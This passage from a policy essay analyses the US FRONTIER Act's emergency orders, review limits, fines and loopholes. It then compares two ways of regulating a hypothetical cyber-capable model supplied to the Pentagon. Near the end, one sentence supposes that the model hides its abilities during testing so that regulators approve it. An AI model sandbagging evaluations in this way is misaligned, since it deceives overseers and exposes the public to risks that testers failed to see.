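The bill is strongest on court review. A provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the commerce secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. This limit might prevent another unexplained letter like the one about Fable 5, but the country might want more than one federal overseer in case the secretary does nothing.

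The secretary would have to give reasons for issuing an order, but the summary doesn't require reasons for declining to issue one. A verifier who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the secretary, who could then decide against acting and give no reason.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has other weaknesses. Anyone could report a serious incident confidentially, but the under secretary would have to read the companies' reports and could ignore the public's. A state attorney general could sue a laboratory for breaking the bill's reporting rules, but the state's case would stop if the U.S. attorney general then sued over the same violations. An administration that wanted to protect a laboratory could therefore stop a state's case by filing its own and pursuing it gently.

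The bill also defines a model as acceptably safe when it has enough protection for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the earlier threshold model, but leaves open whose benefits count. A defence agency could present the convenience of keeping its supplier as a benefit, which would move part of *T* into *L*. The bill excludes lawful federal activity as a source of catastrophic risk. A company could also postpone its public safety report on a model supplied confidentially for national security, as long as the under secretary received the report.

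The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $10 million a day for each violation. A company earning $20 billion a year from a model would bring in about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not stop it. The bill would also make deliberate defiance a crime, which executives would probably take more seriously.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was still unreleased. The revision would preserve stronger state laws and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

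Obernolte had hoped for a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would normally need four Republican senators to pass a bill. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans, so Democrats may have to bargain with Trump.

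A separate regulator is probably the hardest remedy to win. In March 2026 the White House said it preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft preceding the FRONTIER Act would have given the work to CAISI, along with $300 million over three years. That would have greatly eased CAISI's funding shortage but kept it inside the Commerce Department.

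### One risky model under two systems

Suppose a laboratory that supplies AI to the Pentagon has a new model that is very good at finding software flaws. The model's safeguards are weak, and the true chance that its release causes serious harm is 5%. As in the threshold model, the harm would cost $100 billion, and delaying the release would cost the public $2 billion and the state another $4 billion in disrupted military work.

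Under the late-2026 arrangements, the laboratory chooses whether to offer the model for testing. If it does not, the process fails at the first step. If it does, CAISI's testers defeat the safeguards in two days and tell the laboratory and the White House. CAISI cannot stop the release and does not publish what it found. The NSA can examine the model for up to 30 days, but Trump's June order does not specify how officials should respond to an alarming result.

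The decision then passes to officials who also want the model. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomous weapons, partly to ensure it adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also lets agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's aims, according to FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. A laboratory that wanted to hold the model back might worry how officials would interpret that clause.

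Officials who count both costs, which total $6 billion, allow the model's release because its expected harm is only $5 billion, and nobody has to record why. If the laboratory had recently angered the president, the government could respond to the same test results with a letter shutting the model down. Officials might also stop the model after honestly weighing the danger, but the public could not tell which reason was behind the decision. After a release, the FTC or a state could still investigate.

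Under the separated design, the laboratory must submit the model to a regulator that buys no AI and promotes no companies. The Pentagon states in writing what harm a delay would cause. The regulator counts any loss to national defence but ignores the inconvenience of a late contract. It blocks the release and publishes its reasons without describing how to defeat the safeguards. The laboratory can challenge the order in court while it improves the safeguards. Once the risk has fallen to 1%, the expected harm is $1 billion, so the regulator approves the model and explains why. A state or a public-interest group can question the approval.

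This design can still fail if the model hides its abilities during testing, because the regulator may then estimate the risk at 1% from the start and approve the model in good faith. The Pentagon may also exaggerate its losses. If it persuades the regulator that $3.5 billion of its $4 billion cost is a real loss to national defence, the cost of delay rises to $5.5 billion and the regulator approves the model. Much of the Pentagon's evidence would be secret, so a judge or a congressional committee with security clearance would have to check it.

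Blocking the public release may not stop the Pentagon from using the model either. If the law exempts military use, as the FRONTIER Act largely seems to, soldiers could rely on a model that the regulator thought too dangerous to release. Only an inspector with access to classified systems could find out whether the model was causing problems in military use.

The president could also dismiss the head of the regulator and appoint someone who would approve the model. Separating the regulator from the promoter cannot prevent this under current American law. But the new head would have to publish reasons for reversing the decision, and a state or a public-interest group could compare those reasons with the original test results.
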